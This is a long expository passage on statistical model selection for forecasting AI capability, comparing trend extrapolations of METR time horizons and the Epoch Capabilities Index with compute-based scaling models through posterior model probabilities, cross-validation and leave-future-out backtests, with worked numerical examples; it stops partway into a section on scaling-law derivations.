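# Posterior model probability and out-of-sample prediction as ways to choose between scaling-law models and trend extrapolations of AI benchmark performance

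## The models and the two ways of choosing between them

Developers and outside evaluators measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Forecasters fit a statistical model to the scores of past systems and extend it to estimate what later systems will be able to do. Two kinds of model are common. A trend extrapolation fits a curve to past scores by release date and extends it, with no claim about causes. A theory-based model takes its form from a claim about what drives performance, usually the amount of computation used in training ("compute") and the efficiency of the training methods. Below, "model" means only a statistical model, and "AI systems" means the language models and agents being measured.

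A trend extrapolation and a scaling-law model can fit the same past data and still give forecasts that are years apart. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies both to data on the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. If the trend simply continues, AI systems will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029. A model that ties progress to compute puts the same milestone in 2033, because it uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Anyone planning around either date, or a mixture of the two, needs a way to decide how much to trust each model.

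Statistics offers two general ways to choose between models. A forecaster can compute each model's posterior model probability, which starts from how plausible the model seemed beforehand and adjusts for how well it accounts for the data. Or the forecaster can fit each model to part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest, which gives the model a held-out score. The two methods are closely related mathematically, but they can rank the same pair of models differently.

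### Benchmark scores, time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a system gets right, so it has a floor and a ceiling, which make it hard to extrapolate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that guessing alone earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that errors in the questions can keep even a perfect system below 100%. Two systems of very different ability may both score near zero on a hard benchmark or near the top on an easy one. A straight line fitted to rising scores will eventually predict a score above 100%. Forecasters therefore often use scales with no ceiling, two of which are widely used.

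An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks and paid experienced professionals to make timed attempts at most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or a researcher's estimate where there is no usable time. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a trading tool with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times.

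METR turns these attempts into a trend in two steps. It begins by fitting a logistic curve to each AI system separately. In a form equivalent to the one Kwa and colleagues use, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are constants estimated from that system's successes and failures. When t equals h the probability is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β governs how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 1. The curve gives it a two-thirds chance on a 30-minute task and a one-third chance on a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon; the measured 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

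METR then plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. If the logarithms are natural and the dates are in years, the doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by the line's slope. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days for frontier systems released between 2019 and early 2025.

People often misread the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI system runs. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. The points on the plot are estimates whose errors are correlated, which complicates comparing models fitted to them. If the task suite happens to contain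 easy two-hour tasks, every system's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any single horizon for this reason.

METR also warned in May 2026 that its task suite at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published that November. It used much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Before putting several horizons on one curve, a forecaster should check which edition of the suite each comes from.

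The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It pools many benchmarks into one number per AI system by a method from educational testing, item response theory, which compares pupils who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues set out the underlying equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the AI system, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α the benchmark's slope. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates systems near that point. In Epoch's illustration, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a system must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Fitting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once puts systems on a common scale even if they share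 no benchmarks.

The ECI has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, it observed that a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The ECI therefore behaves somewhat like the logarithm of a time horizon, and a forecaster can substitute it for that logarithm in an equation.

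Neither measure is calculated from release dates or compute. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential shape of METR's plot is an empirical finding. Epoch AI likewise fits the ECI from benchmark scores alone. Either series can therefore be the target for both kinds of model without favouring either kind from the start.

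### Two equations for the same points

Written for the time horizon h, the rivals in their simplest form are

Trend extrapolation: log h = a + b × date

Theory-based model: log h = a + γ × (log compute + log algorithmic efficiency)

The constant a has its own value in each. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods multiply the effect of a unit of compute. At an efficiency of 3, one unit does what three units did under the old methods.

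The trend equation assumes that the causes of progress will together keep producing the same growth each year. The date stands in for those causes (money, chips, data and ideas), which have all grown over time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mainly by language models under human direction, point out that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau because it assumes continuity.

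The compute equation assumes that doubling an input always multiplies the horizon by the same factor, which for compute at fixed efficiency is 2^γ. Forecasting the horizon therefore requires forecasts of both compute and algorithmic efficiency. Analysts can estimate compute from spending and chip prices, but they can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that efficiency depends on the compute developers use for experiments. From this they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth.

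A little algebra shows why past scores have trouble separating the two. Suppose that log compute plus log algorithmic efficiency has risen by a steady amount g each year, so that the sum equals c + g × date. Put that into the theory-based equation and it becomes

log h = (a + γc) + γg × date

which is the trend equation with b = γg. While the inputs grow steadily the two equations draw the same line, and steady growth in both compute and horizon is exactly what Whitfill and colleagues take as their starting facts for 2019–2025. The lines part when g changes. They can also part for AI systems away from the frontier, since a small system released late has a recent date but little compute behind it.

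The two kinds of model differ in degree. Someone who fits a straight line to log horizons assumes that progress is exponential and has to decide which AI systems count as the frontier. The theory-based forecast, in turn, relies on trends throughout. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from OpenAI's past record, use OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, hold growth at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and assume that computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Scaling laws, the regular relations between performance and inputs such as compute or data, are hard to assign to either kind. Sarma and colleagues list them both among the strengths of compute-based models and among the findings of trend extrapolation.

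### Posterior model probability

Bayes' theorem, applied to whole models, takes one line:

prior odds × Bayes factor = posterior odds

The prior odds are the ratio of two models' probabilities before the data are seen. The Bayes factor is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data, averaged over the possible values of its constants, with each value weighted by its prior probability.

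In an invented example, a forecaster thinks the theory-based model is three times as probable as the trend extrapolation, so the prior odds are 3 to 1. The trend extrapolation allows doubling times of 4, 7 or 12 months, all equally likely beforehand. The observed scores have probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0 under these doubling times, for an average of 0.04. The theory-based model allows two equally likely values of γ, under which the scores have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, for an average of 0.02. The Bayes factor for the theory-based model is therefore 0.02/0.04, or one half. This makes the posterior odds 3 to 2 and gives the theory-based model a posterior model probability of 60%. With the same Bayes factor but even prior odds, a colleague would give it 33%.

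That calculation used two kinds of prior that are easily confused. The 3 to 1 was a prior on the models, while the equal weights on the doubling times and on the values of γ were parameter priors, one inside each model. A dispute about whether compute really drives progress is about the prior odds, whereas a dispute about whether a 12-month doubling time was ever credible is about a parameter prior, which can change the answer just as much. Suppose the trend extrapolation allowed six equally likely doubling times instead of three, and the scores had zero probability under all the new ones. The average probability it gives the scores would fall to 0.02, the Bayes factor would become 1, and the posterior probability of the theory-based model would rise from 60% to 75%, even though the best-fitting trend line would be unchanged.

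Parameter priors are often wide in practice. For example, when Epoch AI fits the ECI, it gives every capability and difficulty a uniform prior from −50 to 50 on an internal scale. This does little harm when the aim is to estimate capabilities and the data are plentiful. But the width of a prior directly affects a Bayes factor, as the six doubling times show.

Posterior model probabilities also depend on which models are included. They sum to one over those models, so a probability of 60% is conditional on one of the two being right. When two models give nearly the same probability to all the data observed so far, as the trend and compute equations can during steady growth, the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the posterior odds are close to the prior odds.

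### Held-out scores

A held-out score measures how well a model predicts observations that the forecaster left out of the fit. Computing it doesn't require a judgment about which model is more plausible. The usual measures differ in which predictions they score highly.

Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. If the horizons are in base-2 logarithms, an error of 1 means that the model typically misses by a factor of two. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome (for a continuous quantity, the probability density), and higher is better. Unlike root-mean-square error, it depends on how confident the model was. Suppose two models both predict a horizon of 8 hours for the next AI system, and the actual horizon is 16 hours. Both miss by one doubling, so their root-mean-square errors are equal.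 But one model gave its prediction a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the other a full doubling. With bell-shaped uncertainty and natural logarithms, the overconfident model scores −2.2 and the cautious one −1.4. If the horizon had been exactly 8 hours, the narrower prediction would have scored better, at −0.2 against −0.9.

Which observations the forecaster hides matters a great deal. In cross-validation, the forecaster splits the data into several parts, hides each part in turn, and predicts it from the rest. In the extreme case, each part is a single observation, and the sum of the log scores is the leave-one-out score, or ELPD-LOO. Nguyen and Fithian use five-part cross-validation to compare curves for how success falls with task length. Their test bears on the horizon estimates but not on whether the horizons will keep growing exponentially, because it does not use release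 dates. Ho and colleagues check a formula that converts capability into time horizon by fitting it to a random sample of about 60% of the AI systems and predicting the rest, so the hidden systems are scattered among the visible ones.

Tests of this sort measure how well a model fills gaps between data points. If an AI system from the middle of 2024 is hidden, the fit still includes earlier and later systems, so a straight line, a gently bending curve and a compute equation will all predict its score closely. A forecast can use only earlier data. The closest test of forecasting is a backtest, which fits a model to the data up to some past date and predicts what came after. Backtests have few data points, and their errors tend to come in runs, since one unexpected acceleration throws off every later prediction.

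Backtesting a theory-based model also requires a figure for how much compute developers used after the cut-off. The tester can supply the true figure, which checks the equation on its own but uses information that no forecaster had at the time. Otherwise the tester has to use somebody's guess about future compute, and the backtest then checks that guess along with the equation. Trend extrapolations avoid this problem because their only input is the date.

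## Mathematical results: what each score measures

A Bayes factor, like a comparison of held-out scores, measures how well two models predict, because each model's log marginal likelihood is a sum of log scores for predictions. The log marginal likelihood differs from the leave-one-out score in how much data each prediction may use, and this difference causes most disagreements between the two methods.

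### The marginal likelihood as a series of forecasts

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this repeatedly to n observations gives the chain rule:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The left side is the marginal likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

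log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the log score for predicting one observation from the earlier ones. For example, to predict the third observation, the forecaster updates the parameter prior on the first two and averages the probability of the third over the resulting posterior. The first prediction uses only the parameter prior.

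The invented trend extrapolation from the previous section, with its three equally likely doubling times and its marginal likelihood of 0.04, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the data were two benchmark scores with these probabilities:

| Doubling time | First score | Second score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 7 months | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 12 months | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The first score has an average probability of 0.2 across the three doubling times. Updating on that score changes their weights from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. With the new weights, the second score has an average probability of 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.2. The product of the two averages is 0.04, as before. Taking the scores in the opposite order gives 0.233 × 0.171, which is also 0.04.

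The log marginal likelihood is the total log score of a series of forecasts, each predicting the next AI system's benchmark performance from the results of all earlier systems. The total is the same in any order, so a forecaster can take the systems in order of release. A Bayes factor then compares two models as a backtest would. Unlike in most backtests, every forecast is only one system ahead, and the total includes forecasts from the first system on, before there is any trend to extend. The early predictions are real forecasts only if the forecaster chose the models and priors without looking at the data.

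### Cross-validation with every amount of data

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, turned the chain rule into an exact link with held-out scores. In leave-p-out cross-validation, the forecaster hides p of the n observations, predicts each hidden one from the n − p that remain, and repeats this for every possible choice of the p. Call the average log score per hidden observation S(p). Fong and Holmes proved that

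log marginal likelihood = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

The first term, S(1), is the leave-one-out score divided by n. The last term, S(n), holds out all the data, so the predictions it scores are based on the parameter prior alone.

The proof averages the chain over all orders, which leaves the total unchanged because every order gives the same total. In a random order, the observation in position k is a random member of the dataset, and the model predicts it from a random set of k − 1 others. Averaging that log score over all orders gives S(n − k + 1). For the two benchmark scores above, S(1) is the average of log 0.2 and log 0.171, or −1.69, and S(2) is the average of log 0.2 and log 0.233, or −1.53. They add up to −3.22, the logarithm of 0.04.

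The leave-one-out score tests a model only after fitting it to all but one of the observations. The marginal likelihood gives equal weight to predictions from every amount of training data, starting with none. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of its terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. With 20 AI systems, those are the predictions made from no systems and from one system. A line needs two points, so the slope in these predictions depends on the parameter prior. A vague prior spreads its probability over slopes from extremely steep to steeply negative. Little of that probability falls near the next observation, so the model gets a very low log score. Its later predictions may be excellent, but they can't make up this loss against a rival with a tighter prior whose later predictions are equally good.

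A simulation by Fong and Holmes shows how strongly the prior can affect the marginal likelihood. They generated 100 points from a straight line plus noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 0.1 on the slope, the marginal likelihood favoured the line over the constant by about 26 to 1. With a prior variance of 10,000, it favoured the constant by about 7 to 1 on the same data. They then counted only predictions made from at least 10% of the data. The line now scored higher than the constant and the quadratic under every prior, and its score changed only from −150.4 with the tightest prior to −150.9 with the widest.

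Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a similar remedy in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022). They argue that the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the prior, is a poor guide to how well a fitted model will predict new data. In some of their comparisons of neural networks, a higher marginal likelihood went with worse predictions. Their "conditional marginal likelihood" omits the first terms of the chain, but the cut-off is arbitrary. Fong and Holmes suggest defaults such as training on 10% or 50% of the data before scoring starts. With 20 AI systems, the score would then include either 18 predictions or only 10.

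### A worked example: is the trend bending upwards?

The influence of a parameter prior is easiest to see when a single constant separates the two models. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether time horizons are growing exponentially or superexponentially, with a doubling time that shortens as growth proceeds. The candidates are

Straight: log h = a + b × t

Curved: log h = a + b × t + c × q

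where t is the release date and q is the square of t, adjusted so that including it leaves the estimates of a and b unchanged. A positive c bends the trend upwards. Both models have the same parameter priors for a and b. The curved model also has a bell-shaped prior for c, centred on zero with standard deviation τ, or c ~ N(0, τ²) for short. The data give an estimate of c with standard error s, and the estimate is 1.5s. That hints at acceleration but falls short of the two standard errors that convention requires.

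If the noise level is known, everything to do with a and b cancels from the Bayes factor. Only the probability density of the estimate of c under each model remains. Under the straight model the estimate is pure noise, with variance s². Under the curved model the true curvature varies as well, so the variance is s² + τ². Dividing one bell curve by the other at 1.5s gives

Bayes factor for the straight trend = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(1.5²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²))

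The square root penalizes the curved model for spreading its predictions widely, and it grows without limit as τ grows. The exponential rewards the curved model for fitting better. It can't fall below 0.32, because even the best-fitting curve makes the data only 3.1 times as probable as the straight line does. The next table gives the Bayes factor for three prior widths, and the probability of curvature for forecasters with different prior probabilities.

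| Prior width τ | Bayes factor for the straight trend | Updated estimate of c | Curvature, from a prior of 5% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.8 | 0.75s | 6% | 55% | 83% |
| 10s | 3.3 | 1.49s | 1.6% | 23% | 55% |
| 100s | 32 | 1.50s | 0.2% | 3% | 11% |

Between the last two rows, τ rises from 10s to 100s and the evidence for the straight trend over the curved model grows tenfold. The curved model's forecast hardly changes, because the updated estimate of c changes by only 1%. For example, with base-2 logarithms, s = 0.1 and a date at which q = 10, the curved model's central forecast is 2.80 times the straight one when τ = 10s and 2.83 times when τ = 100s.

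The posterior probability also depends on the prior odds. In the middle row, a sceptic who starts with a 5% probability of curvature ends at 1.6%, while someone who starts at 80% still thinks curvature more likely than not.

*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) splits a marginal likelihood into two factors. The first is the probability of the data under the best-fitting constants. The second, the Occam factor, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the parameter prior overlaps with values that fit. For a uniform prior, it is the width of the well-fitting range divided by the width of the prior, so it tends to zero as the prior widens. In the curvature example, adding c brings an Occam factor of 0.40, 0.098 or 0.010 for the three prior widths. At τ = 10s, adding c improves the fit by a factor of 3.1. Multiplying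 this by 0.098 gives 0.30, the reciprocal of the Bayes factor of 3.3 in favour of the model without c.

A held-out score gives a different answer from the same data. With plenty of observations and a wide prior, the leave-one-out score comes close to Akaike's information criterion (AIC). On the log-score scale, AIC is the log probability of the data under the best-fitting constants, minus 1 for each constant. The curve gains 1.125 in fit and loses 1 for c, so it leads the straight trend by about 0.1, for practical purposes a tie, whether τ is 10s or 100s. By contrast, with even prior odds and τ = 100s, the posterior probability of the straight trend is 97%.

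The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard approximation to the log marginal likelihood, implies a prior width, although some analysts use it to avoid choosing a parameter prior. BIC subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each constant. With 100 observations, the deduction for c is 2.3, and BIC gives odds of about 3.2 to 1 for the straight trend, almost the same as setting τ to 10s.

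### The Bartlett and Jeffreys–Lindley paradoxes

Statisticians have known about this behaviour for decades, under two names that they sometimes confuse. In one of these, Bartlett's paradox, the data stay fixed while the parameter prior widens. The Bayes factor for the simpler model then rises without limit, even when that model fits badly. An analyst who chooses an extremely wide prior to be neutral about c thus ensures that the Bayes factor will favour the straight line.

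In the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, the prior stays fixed and the dataset grows. Suppose the estimate of c is always three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of curvature by any conventional significance test. More data make s smaller, so the ratio τ/s rises. Once it passes about 90, the Bayes factor favours the straight trend, and at 1,000 it does so by 11 to 1, even though the significance test still favours curvature. With so much data, an estimate three standard errors from zero is a tiny curvature. That estimate is improbable under the straight model, but even less probable under the curved model, whose prior lies mostly on much larger values.

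For AI benchmarks, Bartlett's version is the more practical worry, because an analyst can easily raise τ/s by choosing a wider prior. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so raising τ/s from 10 to 1,000 with more data alone would take 10,000 times as many observations, far more than the number of frontier AI systems available.

Whether this is a fault in the method depends on what the prior is meant to represent. If s = 0.1 and q = 10 as before, a prior with τ = 100s implies that typical curvature would shift the forecast by 100 doublings, a factor of about 10³⁰. A model with that prior should lose to a straight line. At τ = 10s the typical shift is a factor of about 1,000, and at τ = s it is a factor of two. A forecaster can use these shifts to rule out values of τ whose forecasts nobody would defend, so that the Bayes factor evaluates a model the forecaster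 believes.

*Marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics* (Oaks, Cobb and colleagues, 2019) uses a coin that lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses to show how estimating a constant differs from comparing models. It compares four priors for the chance of heads. Under one prior the coin is probably fair, and under another it usually lands tails. After the tosses, the estimated chance of heads is 0.50 with the first prior and 0.48 with the second, but the marginal likelihood is about seven times as high with the first. For comparing models, Oaks and colleagues recommend basing priors on existing knowledge, or using part of the data to set the priors and the rest to test them. The second option is similar to the training phase that Fong and Holmes propose.

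### When one of the candidates is true

If the list of models contains the true one, posterior model probability is consistent. *Model Selection and Multiple Testing* (Dutta, Bogdan and Ghosh, 2015) defines this to mean that the log Bayes factor for the true model grows without limit as data accumulate. The curvature formula shows that a curved trend is much easier to establish than a straight one. If the trend is straight, the evidence for it grows roughly as τ/s, which is proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If the trend is curved, the estimate of c lies more and more standard errors from zero, and the evidence for curvature eventually grows exponentially with the number of observations.

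Criteria built for prediction lack this guarantee. Dutta and colleagues consider an analyst who uses AIC to decide whether a constant is zero. When it is zero, the analyst still includes it whenever a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of datasets, however large they are. Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness. Fong and Holmes note from earlier work that cross-validation reliably finds the true linear model only if the share of data held out approaches 100% as the dataset grows. Dutta and colleagues tentatively conclude that finding the true model and predicting well are separate goals that one rule may not serve equally well.

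*Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018) gives three examples in which the leave-one-out score gives a simple model only modest support, even though unlimited data agree with it perfectly. In one example, an event happens in every observation. The simple model assigns the event probability 1, while the rival allows any probability between 0 and 1.

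If the rival starts with a uniform prior, the sums take only a few lines. After k successes in a row, the rival gives the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2). By the chain rule its marginal likelihood for n successes is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

The simple model gives the same data a probability of 1, so the Bayes factor in its favour is n + 1, which is 11 after ten successes and 1,001 after a thousand. For the leave-one-out score, the rival predicts each success from the other n − 1, with probability n/(n + 1). The rival's total shortfall is n × log((n + 1)/n), which is 0.95 after ten successes, 0.9995 after a thousand, and always below 1. Exponentiating that shortfall to get a model weight would therefore never give the simple model more than 73%.

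The leave-one-out score multiplies the rival model's latest and smallest error by n. The chain rule sums all of its errors, including the large early ones. The errors shrink with each step, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, accept the arithmetic but dispute its importance. Instead of using weights of this kind, they prefer to report the difference in scores with its uncertainty, or to use stacking, which chooses the mixture of models that predicts best. In this example, stacking puts all the weight on the simple model. They also object that the example assumes one of the candidate models is true, which is almost never the case in real work. Once the rival model has learned that the event almost always happens, it makes nearly the same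 predictions as the simple model, so a forecaster loses almost nothing by using either. Vehtari and colleagues would usually keep the more flexible model, provided it passes its checks, because it is less likely to understate the uncertainty.

They concede that cross-validation is poor at choosing between models whose predictive performance is nearly equal, because it doesn't assume that any model correctly describes future data, and this makes its estimates noisier. In their variation on the example, the event's true probability is 1 − ε, where ε is small. The number of observations needed to estimate a probability to within ε grows as 1/ε², and they expect cross-validation to need far more than that to select the flexible model with confidence.

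In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) extended their criticism to stacking and said that leave-one-out methods don't suit the aims of mathematical psychology. Much of this dispute is about aims. A psychologist may want to know whether an effect is exactly zero, which a bounded score can't establish. A forecaster mostly wants good predictions, so the reply by Vehtari and colleagues is more persuasive for forecasting. But their argument that the choice hardly matters applies only where the models make similar predictions. The straight and curved trends have nearly equal leave-one-out scores, yet their forecasts for the chosen future date differ by a factor of 2.8.

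### When every candidate is wrong

Neither equation for the time horizon is likely to be exactly true. In *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, Clarke and Yao (2023) distinguish two kinds of problem in which no candidate model is true. In an "M-complete" problem, a best predictor exists but is too complex to write down or would take too much data to approximate. In an "M-open" problem, there is no stable process to discover, so the idea of a true model is meaningless. Their example is that no analysis of Shakespeare's complete works could generate a 155th sonnet. Benchmark progress depends on the decisions of a few companies as well as on regularities in training, so a forecaster could reasonably place it in either class.

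Given a stable process and enough data, posterior probability concentrates on the model closest to the truth, even if every model is wrong. The closest model is the one that loses the least log score, on average, compared with predictions from the true process. A held-out score estimates the same loss, so with unlimited data of the same kind, the two methods should agree on which wrong model is best. However, posterior probabilities can become extreme long before they become reliable.

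Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, demonstrate this with a fair coin. One model sets the chance of heads at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, so they are equally wrong and a sensible posterior would give each 50%. But every head multiplies the odds for the second model by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5, so the log odds tend to move further from zero as the number of tosses grows. Chance determines which model they favor. After 1,000 tosses, one of the models has a posterior probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets. After a million tosses, this happens in more than 99% of them.

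Making one model slightly better doesn't quickly fix the problem. If the first model's probability is 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is closer to the truth than the second model, and its posterior probability must approach 1 with enough tosses. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of that error stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The problem arises when the models err in opposite directions, as a trend extrapolation that is too optimistic and a compute-based forecast that is too pessimistic would. Yang and Zhu find no such problem when both models err in the same direction, as with 0.4 against 0.42.

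Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same pattern in published research. They compared a well-known model of the US economy with eight variants, one of which had a posterior probability of 0.99. They then resampled the economic data 1,000 times, in blocks of consecutive observations, and recalculated the probabilities. In 35% of the resampled datasets, some model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models reached that level across those datasets. A modest change in the data could therefore have produced equal confidence in a different model.

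For linear regressions whose models assume the same known noise, Oelrich and colleagues derived how much the log Bayes factor varies from one dataset to another. In simplified notation,

variance = r × D + r² × F / 2

Here r is the true noise variance divided by the variance the models assume. D is the squared gap between the two models' best approximations to the truth, summed over the observations and divided by the assumed noise variance. F measures the flexibility that the models don't share. For the straight and curved trends, F is about 1 because they differ only in c.

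The formula shows why comparisons among a small set of contrasting theories are vulnerable to chance. With 16 observations and two models whose best approximations differ by half an assumed noise standard deviation at each observation, D is 4. If the assumed noise is right, and leaving F aside, the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor is 2, so chance alone typically multiplies or divides the odds by about 7. If the real scatter has twice the standard deviation that the models assume, r is 4 and the typical factor rises to 55. Time horizons carry a similar risk because their errors are correlated, so an analyst who treats the points as independent overstates how much information they hold.

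Held-out scores are subject to the same luck, but good practice is to estimate how much it could matter. Neither coin model has any constants to estimate, so the leave-one-out score is exactly the log marginal likelihood. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 506 heads. The second model then leads by 12 × log 1.5, or 4.9, on both scores, and the two methods disagree only in how they interpret that lead. Exponentiating it gives odds of 130 to 1. Vehtari and colleagues would instead compare it with its standard error, as in a paired test, which they would estimate from how much the difference between the two models' scores varies from toss to toss. The standard error here is 12.8, so a lead of 4.9 is too small to favor either model.

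The standard error can also mislead. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025) lists three conditions that can make the usual normal approximation inaccurate: very similar predictions, badly specified models and small datasets. A comparison of benchmark trends may well meet all three.

Opinion on the Bayes factor is divided. One defence, which Yang and Zhu describe as possibly legitimate, is that extreme probabilities among wrong models are the user's fault for leaving out the true one. In the coin example, adding a third model with a 0.5 chance of heads solves the problem. Oelrich and colleagues make a related point about embedding rival models in a larger family, with a continuous parameter connecting them, so that each model has close neighbours. By contrast, *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (2023) concludes that Bayes factors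 are inadequate for finding the best approximation and that leave-one-out is the best choice among cross-validation methods. That advice comes from work on DNA sequences, where the analyst has no future observations to predict.

### Data that arrive in order

Vehtari and colleagues explain that leave-one-out validation uses existing observations as stand-ins for future ones. It therefore assumes that future data come from the same distribution and that the observations are exchangeable given the model's constants, meaning that their order carries no further information. Benchmark forecasting breaks this assumption. Vehtari and colleagues warn analysts to take particular care with data structured in time.

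Suppose that log₂ of the time horizon curves upward without noise, with a quadratic term of 0.1 × t², and that there is one AI system a year for seven years, with t running from −3 to 3. A forecaster fits a straight line. If the forecaster hides the middle system and predicts it from the other six, the line misses by 0.47 doublings. If the forecaster hides the last system instead, the line misses by 0.93. If the forecaster fits all seven and predicts two years beyond the last, the line misses by 2.1 doublings, a factor of more than four. Most of the errors in the leave-one-out score come from hiding systems between the first and last, so the score understates how badly the line will forecast.

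Leave-future-out validation repairs this with a series of backtests. The forecaster fits the model to the first L observations, scores its prediction of the next M, adds one observation to the fit, and repeats until the data run out:

leave-future-out score = sum, for i from L to n − M, of log p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊ₘ | y₁, …, yᵢ)

*Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2020) describes the method. Refitting the model at every step can take a lot of computing, so the paper also presents an approximation that reuses one fit for many steps, with a check for when the model needs refitting.

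When M = 1, the chain rule makes the leave-future-out score equal to log p(y₁, …, yₙ) − log p(y₁, …, y_L), which is the log marginal likelihood without its first L terms. Comparing two models by this score therefore differs from using their log Bayes factor only in leaving out the first L forecasts, which are made from the least data. An analyst who distrusts a vague parameter prior can drop those forecasts, while one who chose the prior carefully has reason to keep them.

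Forecasters of AI progress want predictions several years ahead. Larger values of M come closer to this, but they use up data quickly. With 20 AI systems, a starting set of 10 and forecasts of the next five, there are only six scores, and neighbouring scores share four of their five targets.

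## Theoretical arguments: what makes a model plausible before the data

Backtests of AI forecasts yield few scores, so the prior odds often decide which model a forecaster trusts. An argument for high prior odds must bear on the dates or scales at which the rival models make different predictions, because an argument that supports both models equally doesn't change the odds. It must also be independent of the scores used to calculate the Bayes factor, or the forecaster will count the same evidence twice.

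### Derivations of scaling laws

The most developed theory concerns training loss, a measure of how badly an AI system predicts the next piece of text. As developers add resources, the loss falls roughly as a power law:

loss = floor + constant × N^(−κ)

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) or the amount of training data. The floor is the randomness in text that no system could predict. The exponent κ determines how quickly the loss falls toward the floor as N grows. When N is the number of parameters in a GPT-type system, κ is about 0.076, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

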